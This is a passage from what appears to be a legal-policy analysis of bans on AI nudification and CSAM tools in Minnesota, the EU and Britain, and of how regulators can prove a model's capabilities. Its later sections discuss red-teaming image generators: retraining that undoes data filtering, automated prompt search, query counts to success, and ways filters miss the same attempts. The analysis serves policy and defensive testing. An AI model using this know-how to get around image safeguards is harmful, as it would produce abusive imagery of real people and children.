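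On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February, the same court had ruled for Minnesota in the case about election deepfakes and counted Mary Franson's 16-month delay against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have found xAI's wait of less than three months more excusable, or they may have thought its free-speech claim was strong.

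The attorney general is the only defendant, and an injunction against him does not ordinarily bind private citizens. A victim might therefore still try to sue under the act, even though news reports describe the whole act as on hold. Few lawyers, however, would want to rely on a statute that an appeals court may soon find unconstitutional. By October 2026, no court had ruled on whether the act violates the First Amendment.

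### Whose speech an image generator produces

The First Amendment protects people who make pictures, but the two sides disagree about whether it also protects a company that supplies the tools for making them. In its complaint, xAI calls the act a ban on "free speech and the tools of visual expression", according to TechSpot. It cites a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. A state that could freely tax or ban ink could stop people from publishing, even though ink expresses nothing by itself.

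The state replies that the newspaper in that case was speaking, while xAI only provides a product that others use to speak. It compares nudification tools to software that unlocks copy-protected films, and quotes a 2024 appeal ruling that selling such software is no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who want to break into bookstores. Under this view, the act regulates what a machine can do and affects the pictures only incidentally.

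The comparison with lock picks is limited because an image generator creates the picture the state objects to, while a lock pick only gives access to books that already exist. If the state could avoid the First Amendment by regulating the tool, it could also ban software that draws unflattering cartoons of the governor. A court is therefore likely to consider the ban's effect on users even if it decides that xAI itself is not speaking.

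The state also argues that xAI cannot bring its users' claims for them because its interests are opposed to theirs. It points out that xAI forbids users to nudify real people, suspends the accounts of those who do and has sued some of them. This argument is persuasive when applied to users who want fake nudes, but less so when applied to someone who wants a joke picture of a shirtless politician, because that user and xAI both want the act to be narrower.

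### Strict or intermediate scrutiny

If the act restricts speech, the next dispute is how strictly a court should review it. A law that targets speech because of what it communicates usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A law that restricts speech only incidentally gets intermediate scrutiny, which means it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

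The state argues that intermediate scrutiny applies because the act applies to a tool's function and treats pictures of politicians and pop stars alike. This is probably the weakest part of its brief, because nobody can tell whether a tool violates the act without looking at what its pictures show. For example, the act may prohibit software that removes a shirt from a picture, but it allows software that adds a hat.

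Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why narrower laws are not enough. The company accepts that Minnesota may ban the distribution of fake nudes made without consent, and points to existing state and federal laws that do so. The state answers that Grok produced large numbers of such images while those laws were in force, that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them, and that the injury occurs when someone makes the picture. It compares laws on distribution to putting buckets under a leak. These are good reasons to regulate tools, but they do not explain why Minnesota's law has no exception for consent and no defense for reasonable precautions. A judge could point to England's law as a less restrictive alternative.

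### Harmless pictures and the challenge to the whole act

Much of xAI's case is that the act is over-inclusive. The table lists xAI's main examples alongside the answers in the attorney general's August brief.

| xAI's example | The state's answer | A difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A picture with no nudity, such as a person in swimwear | The harm is in exposing a part of the body that the person had covered in the original | It treats a mild holiday joke in the same way as a fake nude |
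| A satirical picture of a shirtless politician | Satire is not believable, so the act exempts it; an artist can also use Photoshop | Viewers may believe that the chest is his even if they know that the scene is invented |
| A picture that the person shown agreed to | She can take a real nude photograph | A camera cannot show a patient how she might look after breast surgery |
| A company that bans nudification and enforces the ban | It knows how often people misuse its product and has not stopped them | This fits xAI better than a small company with one incident |

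The second row could matter most, because courts strongly protect political satire. One of xAI's examples is a generated picture of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo. The state relies on the rule from *Falwell* that satire does not claim to state facts. But the act's test is whether people believe the bare body parts are the governors' own, regardless of whether they believe the match took place. A good generator could make the body parts quite convincing.

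xAI is challenging the act as a whole, which lawyers call a facial challenge, so it cannot win with only a few examples of unconstitutional uses. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a facial challenge to a speech law succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. That comparison requires an estimate of both, and the state says xAI has not tried to make one. The complaint reports more than 70,000 referrals to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026 and 50,000 suspended accounts, but gives no figures for lawful pictures that the act would stop.

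The state counts obscenity, sexual images of children and sexual images of adults made without consent among the act's legitimate applications. The act covers only identifiable people, so it avoids most of the problem that decided *Ashcroft*, where the law also covered images of invented children. For adults, the state cites a 2020 decision of the Minnesota Supreme Court, but that case concerned the distribution of real private sexual images, so it is weaker support for penalties over bikini pictures, which may well be the largest group. If a court decided that the state may not ban those, the comparison that *Moody* requires could go against Minnesota.

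Courts can also narrow a law instead of striking it down. The state has asked the federal judges to refer any question about the meaning of "intimate part" to the Minnesota Supreme Court, which could limit the term to bare genitals, buttocks and breasts. That reading would exclude many of xAI's examples from the law, along with many of the pictures that made Grok notorious. A guest on MPR News (2026) said Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California had for its election law, which covered protected political speech.

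The large penalties make the uncertainty more serious. According to TechSpot, xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe up to $50 billion. A judge could impose far less, but a company that can't predict which images the law covers still has a strong reason to block every image that shows much skin.

### Section 230 and people outside Minnesota

The lawsuit relies only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so it does not raise Section 230, which defeated California's removal duty for election deepfakes. By its own terms, the act leaves Section 230 unchanged. To rely on Section 230, xAI would have to argue that the user, not the company, provided an image that xAI's own model generated. Its complaint describes Grok's output as images "that users create." That description would help xAI under Section 230, but it also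 supports the state's argument that xAI is not speaking.

The company has not challenged the act's reach beyond Minnesota either, though the wording leaves room for such a challenge. A court can hear a civil case if the victim or the company resides in the state, and the act does not require the user to be there. If a man in Texas uses a Californian company's website to make a fake nude image of a woman who lives in Minneapolis, she can sue the company under the act. The company could argue that the US Constitution requires a stronger connection between a defendant and the state whose courts hear the case.

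xAI's changes for Minnesota users therefore did not remove all of its legal risk. Blocking by location protects Minnesotans from other people in Minnesota, but users elsewhere can still nudify their photographs. To avoid every possible claim, xAI would have had to disable nudification across the country or identify which people in the photographs lived in Minnesota, which would create a privacy problem.

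## The European Union's test of capability and safeguards

Under Minnesota's act, a company can be liable for a nudified picture even if it tried hard to prevent it, whereas in the European Union the company's precautions can decide the case. Article 5 of the AI Act lists the AI practices that are illegal throughout the EU, and two new prohibitions under it began to apply on December 2, 2026. They ban tools made to produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery, as well as other tools that can readily produce such material, but the latter only if they lack adequate safeguards.

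The EU added the prohibitions through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new articles. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also contains the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble that give the legislature's reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 12 contains much of the detail about what companies must do.

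### The material the ban covers

Point (ba) of Article 5 covers realistic images, videos and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. A fake sexual audio recording in a real woman's voice can therefore qualify. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent.

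Under point (ba), consent must be explicit, informed, freely given and "for that generation or manipulation," so a woman who agrees to pose for a nude photograph has not consented to a synthetic one. Virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations remain lawful with such consent. In exceptional cases, such as an emergency, doctors may also use these tools to treat someone who cannot consent.

Under recital 12, realism depends on whether the person's face, voice or body is credible, even if the scene is not. An image of a naked politician riding a dragon would count as realistic if the body looked believable, but not if it were cartoonish or physically impossible. Point (ba) has no exception for satire.

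Paragraph 1b excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity. The ban therefore does not cover software that brightens a nude photograph or replaces its background, even if the photograph was leaked.

### How to decide whether a provider is liable

A provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. Paragraph 1a limits the provider's liability, and an authority can apply it in three steps:

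1. **Purpose.** Is producing the prohibited material the system's intended purpose? The AI Act looks for this in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the answer is yes, the ban applies.
2. **Predictable output.** If not, do the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification? If the answer is no, the provider may supply the system.
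3. **Safeguards.** If so, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report? The ban applies only if it does not.

An app that advertises its ability to undress people fails at the first step. The popular photo editor with no nudity filter passes the first step but probably fails the other two, although its developer would have a good chance of acquittal in England. The EU's test thus covers careless suppliers of general-purpose tools, whom the British Parliament left to later regulations.

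An app for making nude pictures of consenting adults is harder to classify. Under recital 12, a system intended for intimate material should come with a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A provider that accepts any uploaded photograph would struggle to show that the app's purpose was limited to consensual images. This is similar to section 99 in England, where the supplier of such a tool has to prove that it took all reasonable steps.

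The ban applies to providers once they supply a system. Recital 12 expressly leaves them free to develop the technical ability to generate images, so a laboratory may train a model that can depict naked bodies and add safeguards before release.

### Training data as evidence

Training is one of five features that can make an output foreseeable. An authority does not have to show that any training picture was illegal, or that a particular one influenced the output. If a developer trained a model on ordinary portraits and adult pornography, the dataset is evidence that the model can put a real woman's face on a naked body.

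A clean dataset does not prove that a system is lawful, because the authority can rely on the system's capabilities instead. It could ask the system to undress a consenting volunteer in a photo, and the result would be better evidence than an inference from the training data. Capability is also only evidence, so a system that can produce the prohibited material remains lawful if its safeguards are good enough.

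Recital 12 lists eight kinds of safeguard, starting with data cleaning, and none is compulsory. A company that hosts its model could keep a mixed dataset and rely on its filters. A company whose only safeguard was removing every explicit picture might still break the rule. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering removed only part of a model's unsafe output.

The test concerns what a system will predictably produce, so it avoids several loopholes in training-data laws. A developer cannot avoid the test by training on synthetic pictures or imitating another company's model if the finished system still digitally undresses people. Authorities also depend less on the developer's records, although EU product law lets them demand technical documents, which may show what the developer knew.

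### When using a tool is illegal

A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. An advertising agency may retouch photos of shoes with an editor that has no safeguards, and it is not liable if the editor unexpectedly returns a nude picture. But the agency is liable if it gets around the filters of a lawful assistant to make a fake nude for a client.

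The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The prohibition therefore doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI on his phone to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image, although he acts for the prohibited purpose. His conduct has to be dealt with under national criminal law. Recital 15 leaves such law in place but requires member states to respect the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct.

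Recital 13 allows companies to try to produce CSAM to test their own safeguards, but only where national law provides a defense. The same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and criminal in another. For images of adults, testers can avoid this problem by using photographs of consenting colleagues.

### How the safeguard test entered the law

The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal did not include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Spain asked for one after the Grok episode. In member states' February comments, collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Spain treated the matter as a "red line" and France offered narrower wording.

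| | Spain's draft | France's draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a tool unlawful | Its aim or effect is a false intimate scene without consent, and significant harm is likely | Someone designed it to make sexual content without consent, or CSAM | Such material is its purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible outcome with inadequate safeguards |
| Role of safeguards | None stated | None stated | Can make a general-purpose tool lawful |
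| General assistant that undresses people on request | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered if its safeguards are inadequate |

France argued that criminal law mostly operates after the harm and cannot keep a tool off the market. But France's "designed to" wording tested a tool's purpose, so it would probably have missed Grok, whose misuse had prompted the debate. Spain's wording would have covered Grok, but it could also have made a provider with excellent filters liable for a single harmful picture that got past them.

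Other governments were cautious. Ireland supported a ban but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Belgium supported Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions at that stage because companies needed time to prepare for the other changes.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on March 13, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026). Parliament adopted its own on March 26 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas, the Council's version focused on nudification apps and child sexual abuse material, while Parliament's focused on non-consensual intimate content. The final text sets out the conditions for liability in more detail than either version.

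In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April brief for the human rights organization AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that the ban should cover only systems without adequate safeguards, because nobody can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard. They also wanted liability to depend on a system's functions, possible uses, objectives and training data, a list that resembles the one in the final article. When negotiators reached a deal on May 7, the ban had separate rules for tools with a prohibited purpose, tools without reasonable safety measures, and deployers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The regulation was signed on July 8, the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports, and entered into force on July 27.

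*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other civil liberties groups, calls the prohibitions "rushed." Only about ten weeks passed between the deadline for the member states' comments and the deal. Article 112 of the AI Act already provided for a yearly review of the list of banned practices, with public consultation, and EDRi argues that the EU should have used it.

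Supporters can reply that the gap was real and urgent. McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty." The Commission's Article 112 report also identified a potential gap, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a summary on a Portuguese government site. But that report already mentions the May deal, so it is better support for the need for a ban than for the process that produced the wording. AlgorithmWatch welcomed a ban in April but still joined EDRi's June paper, which urged Parliament to reject the whole package. Much of that paper concerns other changes, such as delays to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

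### Three uncertain phrases

Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 gives a rate at which an output becomes "reproducible." If a generator blocks 9,999 of every 10,000 requests for nude pictures, a million requests will still produce about 100. A regulator could call that reproducible because the rate is predictable, and the provider could reply that no particular user can expect to succeed. The outcome would then depend on how many attempts the testers made and how skilled they were.

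It is also unclear whether an authority should judge reproducibility with the filters on or off. If they are on, a well-protected system passes before anyone examines its safeguards, and the provider could argue that it has no duty under Article 5 to correct later misuse. Judging the system's underlying ability first and its filters second would give each part of the test a purpose. But the article refers to the system as a whole, which normally includes its filters.

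"Significant technical modification" could refer to the effort a change takes or to its effect. A user may need only a minute to load a ready-made adapter that can give the model a new ability. Under a test based on effort, the provider would be responsible for what that user can do, but under a test based on effect it might not be. Recital 12 gives some support to the effort test, because under it providers should account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant modification. Clever wording in a prompt is one example.

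The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Recital 12 is more lenient and accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers will want to rely on the recital because no filter is perfect. A court can use the recital to interpret the article, but under EU case law it cannot override the article's wording.

The recital also sets a minimum for safeguards, which are adequate if they match the state of the art *and* demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company that installs the same filter as its competitors could still fail if the filter does not work well. The standard will rise as methods improve, so a system that was adequate in 2026 may not remain so.

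Euronews reported that providers must prove that their systems meet the standard, but the legal article makes inadequate safeguards a condition of the ban. This suggests that the authority must prove that the safeguards are inadequate. Providers will still want to keep their test results, since the word "demonstrably" implies that someone can produce evidence.

Defenders of this vagueness can reasonably argue that if Parliament and the Council had set a maximum failure rate or required particular filters, developers might have designed systems to pass that test and ignored other weaknesses. A flexible rule can also demand more of a large hosted service than of a small one. The vagueness is hardest on providers that want to comply but do not know what is enough. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect,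 with public comments open until January 8, 2027, so providers had to comply before the guidelines were final.

EDRi also warns that companies will filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting sexual health information and consensual adult expression. Recital 12's exclusions partly address this by protecting consensual images and nude pictures of people who do not exist. But providers still have an incentive to filter too much, because they risk a large fine for blocking too little and usually nothing for blocking too much.

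### Open-weight releases

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 5. A developer that publishes only a model's weights can still argue that Article 5 doesn't cover it, because the article applies to systems rather than models. Anyone who turns those weights into a one-click app is clearly supplying a system. The developer's argument is weaker if it also publishes software that makes the model ready to use. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them.

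A hobbyist who gives away an adapter may also fall outside the rule for providers. The AI Act defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the product is free. English law would be stricter for an adapter designed to generate CSAM, since section 72, once in force, will cover making and possessing such an adapter.

If the ban does apply to an open release, the developer has fewer safeguards to choose from. An authority could hardly call it significant modification if a user could switch off a filter that runs beside the model just by changing a setting. Safeguards inside the weights, such as data cleaning and refusal training, are harder to remove, but Creţu and colleagues found that a modest amount of further training could undo data filtering. The case could depend on whether that amount is "significant", and the answer might change after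 release if a third party publishes an adapter that lets other users skip the training.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want whoever removes the safeguards to be liable, rather than the original model's provider. EDRi similarly argues that a provider should not be liable just because someone can adapt or misuse a general-purpose system. The final text reflects much of this, because a careful provider is not responsible for significant modifications by others. It gives less protection to a developer whose safeguards a beginner can switch off.

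Recital 12 also adjusts the duty to correct misuse. Corrective measures must be reasonable for the particular system, "including its release and distribution strategy." A company that hosts its model can block a new method of misuse the same day. An open-weight developer can fix the next version, withdraw the old one from its own page and ask other sites to remove copies, but it cannot change the copies on people's computers.

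This concession is realistic, but it could reward developers for releasing models in a way that prevents later correction. An authority could avoid that by expecting more of these developers before publication. The phrase "reasonable for the specific AI system" can support this expectation, since a developer that will lose control of its model has good reason to test it more thoroughly beforehand. The burden would fall most heavily on small open-source projects, which have less money for testing than companies that run hosted services.

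### Enforcement and its first days

Which authority supervises an AI tool depends on who made it and whether it is part of a very large online platform. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission also has enforcement powers over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. It would probably be responsible for Grok on either ground. A national authority would normally be responsible for a nudification site that runs on somebody else's open-weight model.

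Many national authorities were not ready to enforce the AI Act. While the ban was pending, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* found that only eight member states had designated the authority they needed. Luxembourg's regulator said it could not enforce the Act until a national law gave it the power. Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had already passed such a law.

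The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudification business with €2 million in revenue could therefore be fined at most €140,000. The Commission says people and organizations can complain to the authorities or enforce the bans directly in court, which may help victims in countries whose regulators are slow to act.

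On December 2, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. It made these first requests under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, so they went to the companies through which people find the apps. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law.

That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation produced the figure in research for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed.

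One day is too short to judge a ban. But sites made to undress people in images are the easiest cases under Article 5, because their purpose is enough to ban them and nobody has to decide what "reproducible" means. If they are still online in a few months, the cause will be weak enforcement rather than vague wording. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared a ban that nobody enforces to "a speed limit without speed cameras."

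The ban applies to foreign developers that offer their tools to people in the EU, but EDRi points out that European companies can still develop banned systems and export them. The AI Act regulates what companies supply and use in the EU, so this gap affects every practice listed in Article 5. English law goes further, because making a prohibited tool is an offense wherever the customers are. Exported tools can also harm people in the EU, since a customer abroad can upload a photograph of a woman who lives in the EU.

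## Proving what a model can do

The EU's ban and Minnesota's act both depend on what a tool can produce, so someone has to prove what it can do. When a charge concerns an image, the prosecutor can show the jury the file. To prove a capability, an investigator has to run the tool, and the result depends on how hard the investigator tries. One success shows that the capability exists, but even a hundred failures don't rule it out, because another attempt might succeed.

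A regulator needs only one prohibited picture to prove that an image generator can produce them, but the developer can't prove that it never will. Creţu and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers don't yet understand image models well enough to prove mathematically that no input will produce a prohibited picture. Testing can't prove this either, because each picture depends on both the prompt and the random noise the model starts from, and nobody could try every combination.

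Researchers tried to generate the Pokémon character Sprigatito with simple prompts and with 20 descriptions of the character, running each description five times, and every attempt failed. By themselves, 100 failures would be consistent with a success rate of almost 3%. The negative result is convincing mainly because the character did not exist when the developer collected the training pictures, an argument that developers can seldom make about children or nudity.

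What a test can prove also depends on the tester's access to the model. An outsider testing a hosted service can usually only send prompts, and the company may have changed the model by the time a case reaches court. Someone who has the weights can keep running the same version for years and can also retrain it. Creţu and colleagues retrained their filtered models in less than an hour, after which the models needed at most one more attempt than unfiltered ones to produce the target picture. A model's failure to produce something on a company's website is therefore weak evidence that someone with the weights couldn't make it do so.

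### Counting the attempts

Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of attempts, or queries, a user needs. Suppose one query succeeds with probability r. It fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^n

They look for the smallest number of queries, n, that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If one query in five works, r is 0.2 and n is 14, because 13 queries give a 94.5% chance and 14 give 95.6%. If one query in 1,000 works, n is 2,995. When r is small, n is approximately 3 divided by r.

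| Chance that one query succeeds (r) | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one success | Expected successes in a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million | 1 |

A developer can use the middle column to plan its own tests. If the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, the chance of 2,995 failures in a row would be less than 5%, so a developer that sees that many can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million failures in a row and would have to check every picture.

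The formula assumes that queries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real queries are not. A success rate of 0.001 could mean that every prompt works once in 1,000 tries, or that one prompt in 1,000 works every time. The second case is worse, because a user who finds the prompt can repeat it and share it. When Creţu and colleagues used a program to search for better prompts, the number of queries needed fell from 12 to 9 for one filtered model and from 9 to 7 for the other. A test report should therefore give both the average success rate and the rate for the best prompts the testers found.

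The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a success. In the filtering experiment, the researchers counted a picture as a success if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child in glasses, and the raters sometimes disagreed. Jurors could likewise disagree about whether a generated person looks under 18. A stricter definition of success would lower r without any change to the model.

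### Which rate is "reproducible"?

The EU's test is whether the prohibited material is a "reproducible" outcome. Read literally, the word would cover almost any prohibited output, because an image model given the same prompt and the same starting noise should generate the same image again. An expert with the weights could repeat even a one-in-a-million result in front of a judge. That reading is so broad that a court is more likely to ask how often users get the result.

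A court should have no difficulty calling the result reproducible at r = 0.2, since an ordinary user could expect it within minutes. The question is harder at r = 0.001. A person who spent 30 seconds on each query would need about 25 hours to make 2,995 of them, which would discourage most casual users. The number of queries would not discourage someone who automated them, since a computer taking five seconds per picture would finish in a little over four hours.

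Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose how long a model should withstand an offender, and give 20 years as an example. At five seconds per picture, a model would meet that standard only if fewer than about one query in 42 million succeeded. This figure assumes one offender with one computer, but they point out that offenders may share the costs.

A popular service can produce many prohibited images even if no single user is likely to get one. Suppose it handles 5 million requests a day, and one in 1,000 is an attempt to make a prohibited image. At r = 0.2, those 5,000 attempts produce 1,000 images a day. At r = 0.001, they produce about five a day, or roughly 1,800 a year.

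A court should therefore count successes across the whole service, because the ban is meant to prevent the images and each one may have a victim. The provider could object that the same model would then be lawful on a small site and unlawful on a popular one. This objection is fair against a ban based on capability alone, but weaker under the EU's test, which also considers safeguards, because a large provider can usually afford better ones.

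### When a successful test is a crime

A company can test whether a generator undresses adults by using photographs of consenting employees, but it has no such option for CSAM. A tester who asks a model for an illegal image will have made one if the filters fail, so her legal risk is greatest when the test finds the problem she was looking for.

In November 2025, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing whether their models could generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) warned that a tester could commit an offense by inadvertently creating an illegal image. The lack of testing also affects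 the evidence available to a court, because a developer that has never run such tests may truthfully say that its tests have never produced CSAM.

### The British testing defense

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers create a defense for authorized testers. The power in an earlier version of the bill covered only the investigation of tools made for CSAM. The government replaced it with one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

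The act does not restrict which people or organizations ministers may authorize as testers, and Parliament does not vote on individual testers. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and the memorandum added government officials.

An authorized person may test technology to investigate whether someone made or adapted it to create prohibited material, which is what a prosecutor has to prove under section 72. They may also test whether people could use it to create such material, whatever its maker intended. A company with a general-purpose image generator mostly needs protection for this second kind of test.

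The defense can apply to making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing a tool made for CSAM, and creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult, among other offenses. But the list of offenses it covers leaves out section 99's offense of making or supplying a tool for intimate images of adults. Someone who only runs another company's nudification app is unlikely to commit that offense, because it does not cover possession. A tester who adapts a model to see how easily it could become such an app is at more risk, and might have to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. Ministers can close this gap by adding the offense to the list.

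Regulations may impose conditions on testers, make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine, charge testers fees, and let ministers suspend or withdraw an authorization. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards," but the act leaves their content to the regulations. The government said a group of experts would help design rules to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking, and support the researchers who have to look at them.

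The two sections came into force on June 29, 2026, but they only give ministers the power to make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December, and the new defense protects nobody until they do.

Even with regulations in place, no company would have to test its models, so one that feared what a test might reveal could choose not to run it. Lord Clement-Jones argued in March that developers should have to check a model for this ability before releasing it, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan responded to a question about compulsory testing by citing the existing offenses, the Online Safety Act and the bill.

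### Testing in the United States

American companies face the same problem, and Congress has not given anyone a comparable power to authorize testers. Section 1466A provides a defense for people who promptly destroy or report fewer than three images. This may help someone who comes across a file by accident, but it does not cover producing one. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would also exceed the limit quickly, since at r = 0.2 it could expect its third image by about the 15th query.

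The First Amendment makes testers' legal position harder to predict. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the Constitution protects some but not all AI-generated CSAM. Testers can't know in advance whether what a model produces will be protected. The *Anderegg* ruling is little help to them because it protects possession in a private home, not in a company's office.

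The employees who type the prompts would personally risk prosecution. Prosecutors might never charge an honest tester, but few company lawyers would advise employees to rely on that.

Pfefferkorn and other researchers at Stanford want Congress to create a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Their 2025 proposal, described in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. The article also notes that Arkansas law has an exception for testing. A state exception cannot prevent a federal prosecution, so a company there still needs Congress to act.

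Pfefferkorn cited the Grok episode in a January 2026 essay in The New York Times. In the essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws do not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, "which frightens companies from taking this kind of action." According to the news site Newser, she compared the problem with computer security, where the Justice Department began protecting good-faith researchers in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. She urged Congress not to wait as long this time.

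Congress has considered two bills that would protect related work, but neither would protect someone who deliberately tries to make a model produce CSAM. The Senate's PROACTIV bill would limit civil liability for developers that screen their training data. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

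An offender caught with illegal images could try to use a safe harbor by claiming to be a researcher. To prevent this, Britain requires testers to get authorization in advance, so the police can check a list instead of judging someone's motives afterwards. But ministers may approve only large companies and established charities. A rule based on good faith would be open to more researchers, but they could not be sure it covered them until a prosecutor or court agreed.

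Independent testers also need the company's permission. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forbid researchers to bypass the safeguards, even to assess a threat to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, under which companies would promise not to suspend or sue testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed the idea the same month. The government could still prosecute a tester who had that protection.

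### Evidence without illegal images

Researchers can use a lawful proxy, a harmless picture that stands in for the prohibited one. The filtering experiment used a picture of a child in glasses. Proxies are good at exposing weak defenses. If a user can get a picture of a child in glasses within 12 queries despite a filter meant to remove children, a developer should not rely on that filter to prevent CSAM.

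Passing a proxy test proves much less. Creţu and colleagues doubt that a high number of queries can show that a defense is sufficient, because offenders are highly motivated and may have a lot of computing power and be willing to wait for days. Their study covered only pictures that showed faces, and any bodies were clothed, so the results may not apply to more complex images. A proxy that resembled CSAM more closely would provide better evidence but bring the tester closer to breaking the law.

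A tester can also examine the components separately, by checking whether a model draws realistic children in ordinary scenes and whether it draws nude adults. If it does both well, an authority has good evidence that the prohibited combination is foreseeable, but not proof, because models sometimes fail to combine familiar concepts. One model, for example, drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. If a component is missing, prompts alone probably won't produce the combination, although retraining may add the component. These tests reveal less about the system than about the model, since a hosted service may draw both components and still block the combination.

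Inspecting the safeguards fills part of that gap. An inspector can check which filters a company has installed, whether they cover every way to access the service, and who can switch them off. In January 2026, an inspection would have shown that X's restrictions on the Grok account did not apply to the separate Grok app. The inspector can also test a prompt filter with the image generator disconnected, so that prompts that get through produce no images. This test measures how often the filter fails, but it doesn't show what the model would have generated.

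Filters that scan finished pictures are harder to test, because a realistic test needs illegal images, which few organizations can legally hold. An inspector also has to know whether a system's filters miss the same attempts. If a prompt filter and an image filter each miss one attempt in 100 and their misses are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. The rate is one in 100 if both miss the same attempts.

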